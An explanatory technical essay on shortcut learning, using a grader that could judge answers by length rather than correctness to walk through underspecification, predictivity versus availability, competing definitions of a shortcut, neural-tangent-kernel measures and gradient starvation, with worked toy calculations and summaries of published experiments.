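# Which of Two Correlated Attributes a Trained Classifier Relies On

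## Two attributes that agree on every training example

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph or a piece of text, and puts it into one of a fixed set of categories. Engineers usually build one by collecting examples whose categories they already know and running a training procedure that adjusts the program until its outputs match those categories. An attribute is any property of an input that someone can state and vary, such as colour, length or correctness. Papers also use the terms "feature", "cue" and "concept". In many collections of training examples, two attributes occur together, as when all the cows stand on grass and all the camels stand on sand. A classifier that relies on the animal and one that relies on the background then both match every example. They give different answers only when the animal and background are paired differently, as in a photograph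 of a cow in a desert.

Researchers have studied this problem under several names. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey from TU Darmstadt, lists shortcuts, spurious correlations, confounders and "Clever Hans" behaviour, named after a horse that seemed to understand human language but relied on its questioners' facial expressions. Its examples include pneumonia detectors that depended on hospital identifiers and a sheet-metal manufacturing model that predicted product quality from production speed instead of the forces applied to the metal.

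### A grader and 1,000 pairs of answers

Suppose a company wants to train a grader, a model that scores or ranks outputs, to judge answers to exam questions. It collects 1,000 pairs of answers. Each pair has one correct and one wrong answer to the same question, and a person has marked the correct one as better. By accident, the correct answer is also the longer one in every pair, so the rules "prefer the correct answer" and "prefer the longer answer" both reproduce every mark. To distinguish the two rules, the company would need a pair in which the correct answer is shorter, and it has none.

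Training does not help either. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes a model as a flexible program whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. A loss function measures how badly the model's outputs fit the labels (here, the marks). Gradient descent repeatedly computes how a small change in each parameter would affect the training loss, then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it.

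A toy grader with two parameters makes the trouble visible. Let an answer's score be $w_c$ if it is correct, plus $w_l$ if it is the longer of the two. In every training pair the better answer earns both weights and the worse one earns neither, so the usual classification loss (cross-entropy) comes to

$$\log\left(1+e^{-(w_c+w_l)}\right)$$

on each pair. Only the sum of the weights appears. A grader with $(w_c, w_l) = (4, 0)$ judges purely by correctness, one with $(0, 4)$ purely by length, and both have a loss of about 0.018. On a pair with a short correct answer and a long wrong one, the correct answer's lead is $w_c - w_l$, which is $+4$ for one grader and $-4$ for the other. In this toy case gradient descent moves both weights by the same amount at every step, so that difference simply stays where it was before training began. A real network has to work out both attributes from raw text,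 and there the steps need not be equal.

### Why held-out accuracy cannot reveal the choice

A model can fit its training examples by memorising them, so engineers split their data at random, train on one part and test on the other, called the held-out test set. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) explain in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that such a test provides a guarantee about average performance on future data from the same distribution. This guarantee is useful, but it covers only that average performance.

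If the company had collected 1,200 pairs and held back 200 for testing, the correct answer would be the longer one in those 200 as well, and both rules would score 200 out of 200. A larger test set from the same source would not distinguish them. *Dive into Deep Learning* calculates that about 10,000 test examples are enough to estimate an error rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, but both rules would have the same error rate on those examples.

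*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) defines the $\varepsilon$-optimal set as all functions whose expected loss on the training distribution is at most $\varepsilon$. When two of these functions disagree on a two-way choice, one of them is wrong, so if the loss is the error rate, they disagree on at most $2\varepsilon$ of the distribution. Two graders with 1% error each therefore give different verdicts on at most 2% of pairs like the training pairs, but they may disagree on every other pair. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification, meaning that the data and the training procedure admit many models that perform equally well on held-out data but may behave quite differently elsewhere.

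*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a three-layer network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three attributes separate the two classes in this dataset: shape, location and the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers controlled for location.

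One can sometimes find the correlation in the data without examining the trained classifier. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) suggests training a predictor on only the silent stretches of speech recordings. If the predictor beats chance, something about the recording conditions correlates with the class. The company could do a similar check by sorting its pairs by length, but only if someone thinks to consider length. A given model may not use a correlation found this way, and chance-level performance on the silences does not rule out a correlation in the speech itself.

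The agreement becomes a problem under distribution shift, when the inputs in use follow a different distribution from the training inputs. Suppose the grader is used at a school where good students write short answers and weak students write long ones. Its inputs would then include conflict inputs, on which the two attributes point to different labels. Lee and colleagues observe that a single labelled picture of a cow in the desert is enough to decide between an animal classifier and a background classifier. Similarly, one short correct answer and one long wrong answer would be enough to decide between the two pure grading rules. The pair would be less informative about a grader that mixes the two attributes. In the toy grader, it reveals only the sign of $w_c - w_l$, not the size of either weight.

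### Predictivity, availability and reliance

The answer grader's designers want it to judge answers by correctness, so correctness is the intended attribute (papers often say "core feature"). Length is the shortcut attribute because it predicts the label in training, but the designers do not want the grader to judge by it.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two properties that an attribute has whether or not a model comes to rely on it. Predictivity is how often the attribute, used alone, gives the right training label. In the 1,000 pairs, it is 100% for both correctness and length. Availability is how easily a given model can extract the attribute from its input. Length is presumably much more available than correctness, because words can be counted directly from the text, while judging correctness takes knowledge of the subject.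 Hermann and colleagues found that a model can rely on a sufficiently available attribute even when another is more predictive.

A trained model's reliance on an attribute is how much its output changes with that attribute when the other attributes stay fixed. One could measure the grader's reliance on length by padding an answer with sentences that don't affect its correctness and checking whether the grade rises. An attribute can predict the labels without the model relying on it. *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on text classifiers, therefore distinguishes the attributes that correlate with the labels in the data from the subset that the trained model exploits.

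### Full and partial correlation

The two attributes are fully correlated in the 1,000 pairs, which contain no conflict inputs. Real collections rarely have full correlation, but researchers can filter them to produce it. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) filters restaurant reviews, keeping for training only positive reviews that mention the ambiance and negative reviews that don't. This gives 4,038 training examples, with 4,279 reviews that break the pattern used as test cases.

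Under partial correlation, a few conflict inputs remain. Suppose the correct answer is the shorter one in 50 of the 1,000 pairs. The predictivity of length drops to 95% while that of correctness stays at 100%, so relying on correctness now gives a lower loss. A held-out test from the same source also contains about 5% conflict pairs, but its overall result gives only limited information. A grader with 95% accuracy may always be judging by length, or it may be judging by correctness and making ordinary mistakes. Its accuracy on the conflict pairs alone would be 0% in the first case and perhaps 95% in the second, so the company has to count those pairs separately. A perfect score on the training pairs doesn't show that the model relies on correctness either, because *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes that a model with very many parameters may memorise the exceptions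 and use the shortcut for the rest.

When two attributes are only partly correlated, using the shortcut attribute can make a classifier more accurate. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photograph does not show. If so, the most accurate predictor on such data has to use the ink, and every well-trained model will share this defect. With the answer grader, by contrast, a flawless rule based on correctness exists, and training may or may not produce it. Even a statistically optimal classifier may rely somewhat on the less predictive of two imperfect, correlated attributes, so Hermann and colleagues define shortcut bias as the model's reliance minus the optimal classifier's reliance.

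### Competing definitions of a shortcut

So far "shortcut" has meant whichever attribute the designers do not want the classifier to judge. Researchers have tried to define it more formally but have not agreed on a definition. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed the reasons given in 287 papers for calling a correlation spurious. In statistics "spurious" means non-causal, but only 4% of the papers used the word in that sense. The most common reason was that the correlation does not generalise (44%), followed by irrelevance to the task (36%), harm (28%) and that a human would not use it (18%). A paper could be counted under more than one reason.

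Some formal definitions fail when taken literally. *UNMASK* counts a label and an attribute as spuriously correlated whenever knowing the attribute changes the probability of the label. Both correctness and length meet this condition. Another survey, *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), requires the attribute to be "non-predictive" of the label. Length predicts the label perfectly in the 1,000 pairs, so this requirement can only refer to data beyond the training set. The Darmstadt survey raises a similar objection, that a correlation of exactly one can still be spurious.

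Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test data from the training distribution but fails on data from a different one. By this definition, "prefer the longer answer" is a shortcut because it fails on conflict pairs. But whether a rule counts as a shortcut depends on which different distribution is used. As Bell and Wang point out, researchers rarely specify this, and no rule generalises to every possible distribution. For example, "prefer the correct answer" would fail completely on a test set in which the wrong answers were labelled "better". Nobody would call correctness a shortcut for that reason, because everyone already knows that the grader is meant to identify correct answers.

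Defining a shortcut by conditional independence avoids naming a test set but still requires a deployment distribution. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) splits the input into a core part and a spurious part, where the spurious part adds information about the label beyond the core part during training but not during deployment. Surgical ink fits this definition well, but length in the 1,000 pairs does not, because knowing which answer is correct already determines the label. A grader that judged by length alone would therefore not count as having learned a shortcut. That seems a serious gap for studying full correlation, where neither attribute ever adds information beyond the other.

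Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, instead compare two attributes within one trained model $f$, on inputs that separate them. For the grader, one input is a question with answers A and B, and the output is "A" or "B". Let $\Omega_{\text{len}}$ be all couples of inputs in which the longer answer changes position and the correct answer does not, and $\Omega_{\text{cor}}$ all couples in which the correct answer changes position and the longer one does not. For each set $k$ they compute

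$$S_k(f)=\mathbb{E}\left[\delta_{f(X_i),f(X_j)}-\delta_{Y(X_i),Y(X_j)}\,\middle|\,(X_i,X_j)\sim\Omega_k\right],$$

where $Y$ is the true label and $\delta$ is 1 if its two values are equal and 0 if they are not. Take a grader that goes purely by length. On $\Omega_{\text{len}}$ its output changes while the true label stays put, so $S_{\text{len}} = 0 - 1 = -1$. On $\Omega_{\text{cor}}$ its output stays put while the true label changes, so $S_{\text{cor}} = 1 - 0 = 1$. Length is a shortcut relative to correctness whenever $S_{\text{len}} < S_{\text{cor}}$, and half the difference is the shortcut bias, here 1, the maximum. A grader that goes purely by correctness has $S = 0$ on both sets and no bias.

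This suits the grader better than conditional independence does, because it describes what a particular model does and comes in degrees. But both sets are empty in the company's training data, since any two training inputs that differ in the position of the longer answer also differ in the position of the correct one. Someone therefore has to write new pairs and supply their true labels. Li and colleagues prove that a core attribute can never be a shortcut relative to any other. However, they define the core attribute as the one that matches the true label on every input, including new ones, so whoever labels the new pairs decides which attribute is core.

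Which attribute is the shortcut depends on the intended task, not on whether the correlation is real. The Darmstadt survey distinguishes correlations that exist in the world (waterbirds do spend more time on water) from ones that sampling introduces, such as a photographer's signature that happens to appear only on the waterbird pictures. Either kind can produce a shortcut. The survey adds that if the task were to classify habitats, the background would be the relevant attribute and the bird the spurious one. Geirhos and colleagues likewise place the intended solution "in the eye of the beholder", and say that their network could not have inferred from its training data that it was meant to use shape. Similarly, if the company had wanted a detector of long answers and marked its pairs accordingly, it would have the same 1,000 pairs with the same marks, but correctness would be the shortcut.

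## How predictive each attribute is and how easily it is extracted

A shortcut attribute can sometimes make a classifier more accurate, as surgical ink may do for skin lesions. In these cases, the statistics of the data determine how much weight the attribute should get, but trained networks often give it more than that.

### How much reliance is correct

Suppose the company's markers were sometimes careless, and that correctness and length both come in degrees. For each pair, let $z_c$ be how much more correct the first answer is than the second, and $z_s$ how much longer it is ($c$ stands for core and $s$ for shortcut). When the marker preferred the first answer, $z_c$ and $z_s$ follow bell curves with means $\mu_c$ and $\mu_s$ and a standard deviation of 1. When the marker preferred the second, the means are $-\mu_c$ and $-\mu_s$.

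The sign of one lead predicts the mark correctly with probability $\Phi(\mu)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If predictivity is 0.90 for correctness and 0.85 for length, the values of $\mu$ are 1.282 and 1.036. Suppose also that the leads have a correlation of 0.6 within each class, so that when the better-marked answer is unusually far ahead in correctness, it tends to be unusually far ahead in length too.

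For data like these, no rule is more accurate than a weighted sum of the two leads, with weights proportional to the inverse of the covariance matrix times the means:

$$\begin{pmatrix}w_c\\w_s\end{pmatrix}\propto\begin{pmatrix}1&0.6\\0.6&1\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}1.282\\1.036\end{pmatrix}\propto\begin{pmatrix}1.282-0.6\times1.036\\1.036-0.6\times1.282\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.660\\0.267\end{pmatrix}$$

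Length gets about 0.41 times the weight of correctness. Without the correlation between them within classes, it would get 0.81 times the weight. The correlation lowers the ratio because correctness already provides some of the information in length.

The weight on length reaches zero when $\mu_s = 0.6 \times 1.282 = 0.769$, which is a predictivity of about 0.78. Length alone would still give the right mark 78% of the time, but it would add nothing once the lead in correctness is known. Tanaka and colleagues require this of a spurious attribute at deployment, so length would meet their definition if its predictivity dropped from 0.85 in training to 0.78 in use. Below 0.78 the ideal weight is negative, because a large lead in length then suggests that the lead in correctness is partly luck.

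### Changing availability without changing the information

Hermann and colleagues used this statistical model to test whether neural networks give attributes their ideal weights. To make one training example, they picked a class, drew $z_s$ and $z_c$ from the bell curves for that class, and hid the two numbers in a list of 100 numbers, which was all that the network received. In the simplest version the list is

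$$x=\alpha_s z_s u_s+\alpha_c z_c u_c,$$

where $u_s$ and $u_c$ are random directions of length 1 in the 100-dimensional space. The factors $\alpha_s$ and $\alpha_c$ are the amplification of each attribute. Raising $\alpha_s$ makes the shortcut attribute vary over a larger range, much as repeating it in many parts of the input would.

Amplification doesn't change the information in the input. Anyone who knew the two directions could divide out the factors and recover both attributes exactly, so the ideal rule makes the same decisions whatever the factors are. If a trained network's decisions change when only the ratio $\alpha_s/\alpha_c$ changes, predictivity can't explain the difference.

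The other manipulation, nesting, passes an attribute through a random network of one or more nonlinear layers before adding the result to the input. A model can still recover the attribute in principle, but it has to undo more layers to do so.

### Measuring the excess

The researchers tested each trained network on 900 probe points, a grid of 30 values of $z_s$ by 30 values of $z_c$. The grid contains every combination, so half of its points are conflict inputs. With $\hat y_i$ for the network's decision on point $i$ and $n$ for the number of points, they computed

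$$\text{reliance}=\frac{2}{n}\left(\left|\sum_i\hat y_i\,\mathrm{sign}(z_{s,i})\right|-\left|\sum_i\hat y_i\,\mathrm{sign}(z_{c,i})\right|\right).$$

The score compares how closely a classifier's decisions follow each attribute. Zero means they follow both equally, so a network can score zero while relying heavily on the shortcut. To get the shortcut bias, the researchers subtracted the optimal classifier's score from the network's. They fitted the optimal classifier to the same data by linear discriminant analysis, the standard way to estimate the ideal weights above.

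Hermann and colleagues give both reliance and bias a range of −1 to +1. Reliance has that range if decisions are coded as 0 and 1, but coding them as −1 and +1, like the class labels, would double it. Bias is the difference between two reliance scores, so it can exceed 1. The following table applies the formula to four simple rules for the answer grader, with decisions coded as 0 and 1 and a fine grid. The "reversed" column gives each rule's accuracy if length came to predict the worse answer as strongly as it had predicted the better one.

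| Rule | Accuracy on data like the training data | Accuracy with length reversed | Reliance | Shortcut bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 90.0% | 90.0% | −1.00 | −0.33 |
| Ideal weights | 90.7% | 75% | −0.67 | 0 |
| Equal weights | 90.2% | 55% | −0.19 | 0.48 |
| Length only | 85.0% | 15% | 1.00 | 1.67 |

The rule with equal weights is only half a percentage point less accurate than the ideal rule, a difference a company would hardly notice in a held-out test, but it does little better than chance when length reverses. It has a bias of 0.48 but a negative reliance score, meaning that its decisions still follow correctness more closely than length. A positive bias therefore doesn't prove that the shortcut attribute dominates. Zero bias doesn't make a classifier safe either, since the ideal rule is ideal only for the training distribution and loses almost 16 points under the reversal.

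A smaller problem is that the formula uses absolute values, so the score is the same whether length counts for or against an answer. When the predictivity of length is below 0.78, the ideal rule counts length against an answer. A network that counted it equally strongly in the answer's favour would show no bias, even though it used length in the wrong direction.

### When availability outweighs predictivity

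In the main experiments, Hermann and colleagues fixed the predictivity of the core attribute at 0.90 and the correlation within classes at 0.6. They varied the predictivity of the shortcut attribute between 0.5 and 0.9, and amplified it at least as much as the core attribute. For each setting, they trained ten networks from different random starting points, each on 3,200 examples with 1,000 more for validation, and averaged the results. The default network had eight layers of 128 units with ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero.

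When both attributes had a predictivity of 0.90, the networks relied more on whichever was amplified more, although the ideal rule weights them equally. With enough amplification, the networks relied more on the shortcut attribute even when it was less predictive than the core attribute. Repeating the experiment with correlations of 0.4 and 0.8 gave the same pattern.

The bias also depended on the network's design. Deeper networks showed more bias when the shortcut attribute had a predictivity of 0.85 and 64 times the amplification of the core attribute. In a two-layer network, with equal predictivity and an amplification ratio of 32, ReLU and tanh activations (tanh squeezes values smoothly into the range −1 to 1) produced a larger bias than linear activations. With a single hidden layer, linear networks came close to the ideal rule across the range of settings while ReLU networks did not,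 which is consistent with a mathematical analysis in the same paper.

Nesting had a similar effect. With equal amplification, networks relied more on an attribute that needed little untangling than on a deeply nested one. The evidence is somewhat weaker because each setting had three runs instead of ten. The comparison is also less even, because linear discriminant analysis cannot undo nonlinear layers, so the researchers fitted it to the original values $z_s$ and $z_c$, which the networks never received. Some of the measured bias may therefore come from networks that could not recover the nested attribute, rather than from networks that could but still relied on the easier one. The result is the same for a company choosing a grader, but the remedies differ, since more training or a larger network might fix the first problem but not the second.

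### Circles, birds and smiles

To test the idea on pictures, Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square at random places in an image and set the colour of each shape by the value of one attribute. The square carried the core attribute and the circle carried the shortcut. They trained ResNet-18, a widely used image classifier, on these images. Both shapes started with an area of 400 pixels, and the researchers enlarged the circle up to five times. When the two shapes were equally predictive, the network's bias towards the circle grew with the circle's size. When the circle was four times as large as the square, the network was biased towards the circle even if the circle was less predictive. This may help explain why image classifiers often rely on backgrounds, which usually cover more of a photograph than the object does.

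Their next experiment used Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto pictures of land or water. They kept the bird's predictivity at 0.99 and varied the background's. As the background became more predictive, ResNet-18 classified birds on matching backgrounds more accurately and birds on mismatched backgrounds much less accurately. The optimal classifier's accuracy changed far less. The same happened with CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits, when the network predicted whether annotators had labelled a face "attractive" and smiling was correlated with that label.

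Hermann and colleagues conclude that the background must be more available than the bird, because the background's predictivity does not explain the network's behaviour. Taken alone, this argument is close to circular, because it infers availability from the reliance that availability is supposed to explain. Another possible explanation is that the network has to identify the bird from pixels and will sometimes get it wrong. If it could identify the type of bird in only 80% of pictures, its identification would match the label about 79% of the time ($0.99\times0.80+0.01\times0.20$). A statistician limited to that identification would be right to rely on a background with a predictivity of 0.95. Whether the network's reliance counts as bias therefore depends on whether the ideal classifier must also work from the same pixels. The experiments with lists of numbers avoid this problem, because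 both attributes can still be recovered exactly after amplification.

Changing the pictures directly gives better evidence. The researchers enlarged the bird, turned the background grey, blurred it, added noise to it, or blanked out some of the eight squares around the bird in a three-by-three grid. They trained at least 500 networks for each kind of change. Accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds rose as the background became smaller, less colourful or noisier, even though the background matched the label as often as before. Background changes also affected ResNet-50, a larger network pretrained on the ImageNet photograph collection, when only its final layer was retrained. These changes isolate the effect less well than amplification does, because blanking out most of a lake also makes it harder for anyone to tell that it is a lake. The results still show that a designer can shift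 which attribute a classifier relies on without relabelling any pictures.

### Measuring availability on real data

Researchers can set availability in a synthetic dataset, but they have not agreed on how to measure it in an existing one. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, notes that predictivity has a simple definition while availability is hard to define mathematically. Candidate measures include how well a simple probe can read an attribute from the network before training, and the size of the smallest model that can learn the attribute.

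Paren avoids the problem by using attributes of known difficulty. Each attribute is a string of $d$ bits whose value depends on whether a hidden half of the bits contains an odd or even number of ones. A network has to find the right half among 252 possibilities when $d = 10$ and 184,756 when $d = 20$, so longer strings are harder to extract. Flipping a fraction of the labels sets the predictivity separately. Paren found that transformers, the architecture behind current language models, handled noisy attributes better than simpler fully connected networks did, but handled long strings worse. An attribute may therefore be easy for one kind of model and hard for another. However, the transformer also had about 35 times as many parameters at the same width setting and a different learning rate, so architecture may not account for the whole difference.

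*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) proposes a measure of how predictive an attribute is in a real dataset. It treats the attribute as a labelling $g$ that assigns +1 or −1 to every training input, and defines predictability as the average product of $g$ and the true label. By this formula, an attribute that agrees with 95% of the labels scores 0.90, but the values in the paper, such as 0.950 for coloured digits, are plain agreement rates.

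Their measure of availability uses the neural tangent kernel (the NTK of the title), a table $K$ with one entry for every two inputs. The entry is large if a small training step on one input would also push the network's output on the other a long way in the same direction. Availability is

$$A(K,g)=\frac{g^\top K g}{\lVert g\rVert^2\,\lVert K\rVert_F}.$$

The numerator adds the entries where $g$ gives two inputs the same label and subtracts those where it gives them different labels. The denominator removes the effect of the overall scale ($\lVert K\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries). Suppose there are four photographs, showing a cow on grass, a cow on sand, a camel on grass and a camel on sand. The entry is 1 for a photograph with itself, 0.6 for two that share a background, 0.2 for two that share an animal and 0 otherwise, so training on one grass photograph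 mostly carries over to the other. The labelling by background then has an availability of $5.6/(4\sqrt{5.6})\approx0.59$, and the labelling by animal only 0.25.

In experiments with patches in the corners of handwritten digits, Lim and colleagues found that larger patches had higher availability, which agrees with the results for circles and squares. They also trained ResNet-18 to tell dogs from cats on pictures where fur colour matched the species 95% of the time. Without pretraining, fur colour was more available than species, and the network's predictions followed it. The reverse was true after pretraining on ImageNet, which contains many dogs and cats.

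The results for Waterbirds are less convincing. The researchers chose their shortcut labelling from the trained network's predictions on each combination of bird and background. The network classified 47% of waterbirds on land correctly, so they labelled that group "landbird" and left every other group with its true label. They then found this labelling more available than the true one. Since they had built it to resemble the network's behaviour, the comparison is not an independent test. The gap in availability was also small. With the usual classification loss, it averaged 0.0153 over five runs with a reported spread of 0.045. It was clearer with squared-error loss, at 0.0182 ± 0.0079.

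Availability in this sense rose when the researchers made the shortcut attribute agree with the true labels more often. The measure therefore does not fully separate availability from predictivity, even though the two terms were meant to distinguish them.

Lim and colleagues also report a case in which the measure failed. They shrank the birds in Waterbirds by 40% and trained a ResNet-18 from scratch. Its final predictions on the test pictures were closer to a labelling by background alone than to the true labels, but the background labelling had lower availability than the true labels throughout training. The network at first classified every bird as a landbird, which was right for 78% of the training pictures, and only later relied on the background, which matched 95% of the labels. "Always landbird" was itself a shortcut, and the true labels scored higher because they resemble it more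 than the background labels do. The same effect appears in the four photographs, where a labelling that puts them all in one class has an availability of 0.76, higher than that of either the background or the animal. Someone using availability to decide which attributes to check would have ranked the background below the bird.

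## How gradient descent favours one attribute

In the toy grader, gradient descent raised both weights equally because both attributes had the same size, so availability alone doesn't explain how training leads a network to rely on one attribute more than another. Giving the attributes different sizes is enough to produce a preference.

### Two attributes at different scales

Take a linear classifier with two attributes that always agree. On every input of the positive class, length has the value 2 and correctness has the value 1. On the negative class the values are −2 and −1, and the target is −1 instead of 1. The two classes mirror each other, so it is enough to follow the positive one. The output is $2w_1+w_2$ and the squared loss is

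$$L=\tfrac12\,r^2,\qquad r=1-2w_1-w_2.$$

The loss is zero whenever $2w_1+w_2=1$. The weights $(0.5, 0)$, which use only length, satisfy this, and so do the weights $(0, 1)$, which use only correctness. A gradient descent step of size $\eta$ changes the weights as follows:

$$w_1\leftarrow w_1+2\eta r,\qquad w_2\leftarrow w_2+\eta r.$$

The weight on length, $w_1$, moves twice as far at each step as the weight on correctness, $w_2$, because the length attribute is twice as large. If both weights start at zero, $w_1$ is always $2w_2$, so training ends when $2w_1+w_2=5w_2=1$, at $w_1=0.4$ and $w_2=0.2$. Length then contributes 0.8 to the output and correctness 0.2. Length contributes four times as much, though it is only twice as large, because an attribute's scale affects both how fast its weight grows and how much each unit of that weight adds to the output.

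On a conflict input where length is 2 and correctness is −1, the output is $0.8-0.2=0.6$, so the classifier follows length. The result also depends on the starting weights, because gradient descent never changes $w_1-2w_2$ here. A classifier that started at $(0, 1)$ would stay there and rely on correctness.

Adding a second layer makes the preference much stronger. Suppose each weight is a square, $w=u^2$, and training adjusts $u$. This is a two-layer diagonal network, in which each attribute passes through two multiplications by its own $u$ and never mixes with the other attribute. For very small steps, the chain rule gives

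$$\frac{du_1}{dt}=4u_1r,\qquad\frac{du_2}{dt}=2u_2r,\qquad\text{so}\qquad\frac{d\ln w_1}{dt}=8r,\qquad\frac{d\ln w_2}{dt}=4r.$$

Each weight now grows in proportion to its current size, and the logarithm of $w_1$ rises twice as fast as that of $w_2$. If both weights start at 0.001, then $w_1/0.001=(w_2/0.001)^2$ throughout training. If $k$ stands for $w_2/0.001$, the loss is zero when $0.002k^2+0.001k=1$, which gives $k\approx22.1$. By then the larger attribute's weight has grown 489-fold and the smaller one's 22-fold, so the larger attribute contributes about 98% of the output and the smaller about 2%.

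| Model | Starting value of each $w$ | Contribution of length | Contribution of correctness | Output on the conflict input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 | 80% | 20% | 0.60 |
| Squared weights | 0.1 | 80% | 20% | 0.60 |
| Squared weights | 0.001 | 97.8% | 2.2% | 0.96 |
| Squared weights | 0.000001 | 99.93% | 0.07% | 1.00 |

All four classifiers fit the training data perfectly. With squared weights, smaller initial values give the larger attribute's weight more time to outgrow the other's before the error approaches zero.

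### When the learning signal runs out

With two classes, the usual classification loss is the logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-m})$, where the margin $m$ is the output multiplied by the true label, +1 or −1. A positive margin means the classifier is right, and a larger margin means it is more confident. Each example's contribution to every weight's update is scaled by a learning signal, $1/(1+e^{m})$, which is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and 0.018 at a margin of 4. Once one attribute has brought an example to a margin of 4, any other attribute in that example gets less than 4% of the signal it would get at a margin of 0.

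Tachet, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, called this gradient starvation. They studied a simplified case in which one attribute is present in every example and another in only a fraction of them, and showed that the network learns the rarer attribute more slowly. Suppose a grader can detect length in every pair but correctness in only one pair in ten, both at scale 1. If a linear grader starts at zero and trains until its weight on length reaches 4, its weight on correctness will be about 0.35. If length were removed from the data, the same amount of training would raise the weight on correctness to about 1.7. The weight is smaller when length is present because the grader can use length to get a low loss even on the pairs where correctness is detectable, leaving little gradient to increase the weight on correctness.

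Gradient starvation alone doesn't create a preference between two fully redundant attributes in a linear model. In the two-scale example, the shrinking gradient slows the growth of both weights by the same factor, so their ratio stays at 2 to 1. Starvation creates a preference only when the attributes differ in which examples they cover, or when weight growth compounds in the network, as with the squared weights.

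In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) trained a two-layer ReLU network with 500 hidden units on points in a plane. When the two classes overlapped slightly along the horizontal axis, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the researchers shifted the points just far enough for a straight line to separate the classes by a small gap, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, weight decay (a penalty on large weights), dropout and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

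They also proved a theorem. Its "features" are directions in the space of parameter changes, each with a strength $s$ and a final response $z^*$ in the trained network. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if making feature 1 stronger weakens the response to feature 2:

$$\frac{dz_2^*}{d(s_1^2)}<0.$$

Pezeshki and colleagues proved this for two weakly coupled features when feature 1 is the stronger. The proof assumes a binary task, logistic loss with weight decay, and a network so wide that its output is approximately linear in its parameters. The theorem compares networks after training, whereas the usual explanation of starvation concerns how fast features are learned during training. Its features also differ somewhat from attributes in the everyday sense. Length and correctness in the two-scale example always occur in the proportion 2 to 1, so they count as a single feature and the theorem can't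 be used to compare them.

Spectral decoupling is a proposed method that replaces weight decay with a penalty on the network's squared output. In a test with coloured digits, colour matched the label 80% or 90% of the time in the two training sets and 10% of the time in the test set. Ordinary training gave 23.7% test accuracy and the penalty gave 68.4%. Both networks had learned colour, since both scored 9.4% on blank images that carried only the misleading colour, but the penalised network's predictions from colour were less confident, so the digit's shape could outweigh colour.

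This shows that a network can learn the slower attribute alongside the faster one. It's weaker evidence that starvation caused the original failure, because a quarter of the labels were wrong, so shape could predict at most 75% of them. Colour was more predictive in training, which would have favoured it even without starvation. The researchers acknowledge that they also tuned the method's settings on the test environment.

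### What the neural tangent kernel adds

Real networks have no separate weight for each attribute, but the neural tangent kernel still gives a way to study them. The kernel is a table $K$ whose entries measure how much a training step on one input changes the output on another. In a very wide network, this table hardly changes during training, so the initial table determines what the network will learn.

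The four photographs of a cow or camel on grass or sand show how. The entries were 0.6 for two photographs with the same background, 0.2 for two with the same animal and 0 for two that share neither. Now train only on the cow on grass, labelled +1, and the camel on sand, labelled −1. These photographs share nothing, so training on one does not disturb the other. With squared loss and outputs that start at zero, the final output on a new photograph is the sum of its table entries with the training photographs, each multiplied by that photograph's label. For the cow on sand this is

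$$0.2\times(+1)+0.6\times(-1)=-0.4,$$

so the network calls it a camel. The decision follows whichever attribute makes two photographs more alike in the table.

The table also determines the speed of learning. An eigenvector of $K$ is a pattern of values over the training inputs that $K$ multiplies by a single number, its eigenvalue $\lambda$. The part of the error along that eigenvector shrinks as $e^{-\eta\lambda t}$. With all four photographs in the training set, labelling by background is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1.4 ($1+0.6-0.2$), and labelling by animal is one with eigenvalue 0.6. In the time a network trained on background labels takes to remove 95% of its error, one trained on animal labels would remove only 72%.

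Lim and colleagues work out these eigenvalues for a linear network whose training inputs form clusters, such as waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land. Directions that point towards the larger clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them sooner. In most biased datasets, the two attributes agree in the larger clusters. The researchers also mapped the image regions behind each eigenvector in a small nonlinear network. The maps for eigenvectors with large eigenvalues concentrated on the background in Waterbirds and on the added patch in handwritten digits.

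Learning speed determines which attribute a network uses when training stops early, or when the fast pattern already fits every label and leaves no error for the slow one to correct. If a dataset contains conflict inputs and training continues until the network fits them, it eventually learns the slow patterns too, so speed alone does not determine which attribute the fully trained network uses.

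### Are linear networks free of the bias?

Hermann and colleagues used the same kernel to argue that ReLU networks are biased towards available attributes but linear networks are not. This seems to contradict the linear example above, where doubling the scale of length made it account for 80% of the output. The discrepancy comes partly from how they measured bias and partly from the noise in their data.

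In the theorems, two attributes have scales $a_1$ and $a_2$ and class means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$. A larger mean makes an attribute more predictive. The researchers write the trained network's output as a weighted sum of eigenfunctions, which extend eigenvectors from a list of training inputs to all possible inputs. They then change an attribute's scale in the formula for the sum's weights and calculate how well the new function aligns with the old one, ignoring overall size. They call the network biased if this alignment is more sensitive to one attribute's scale than to the other's.

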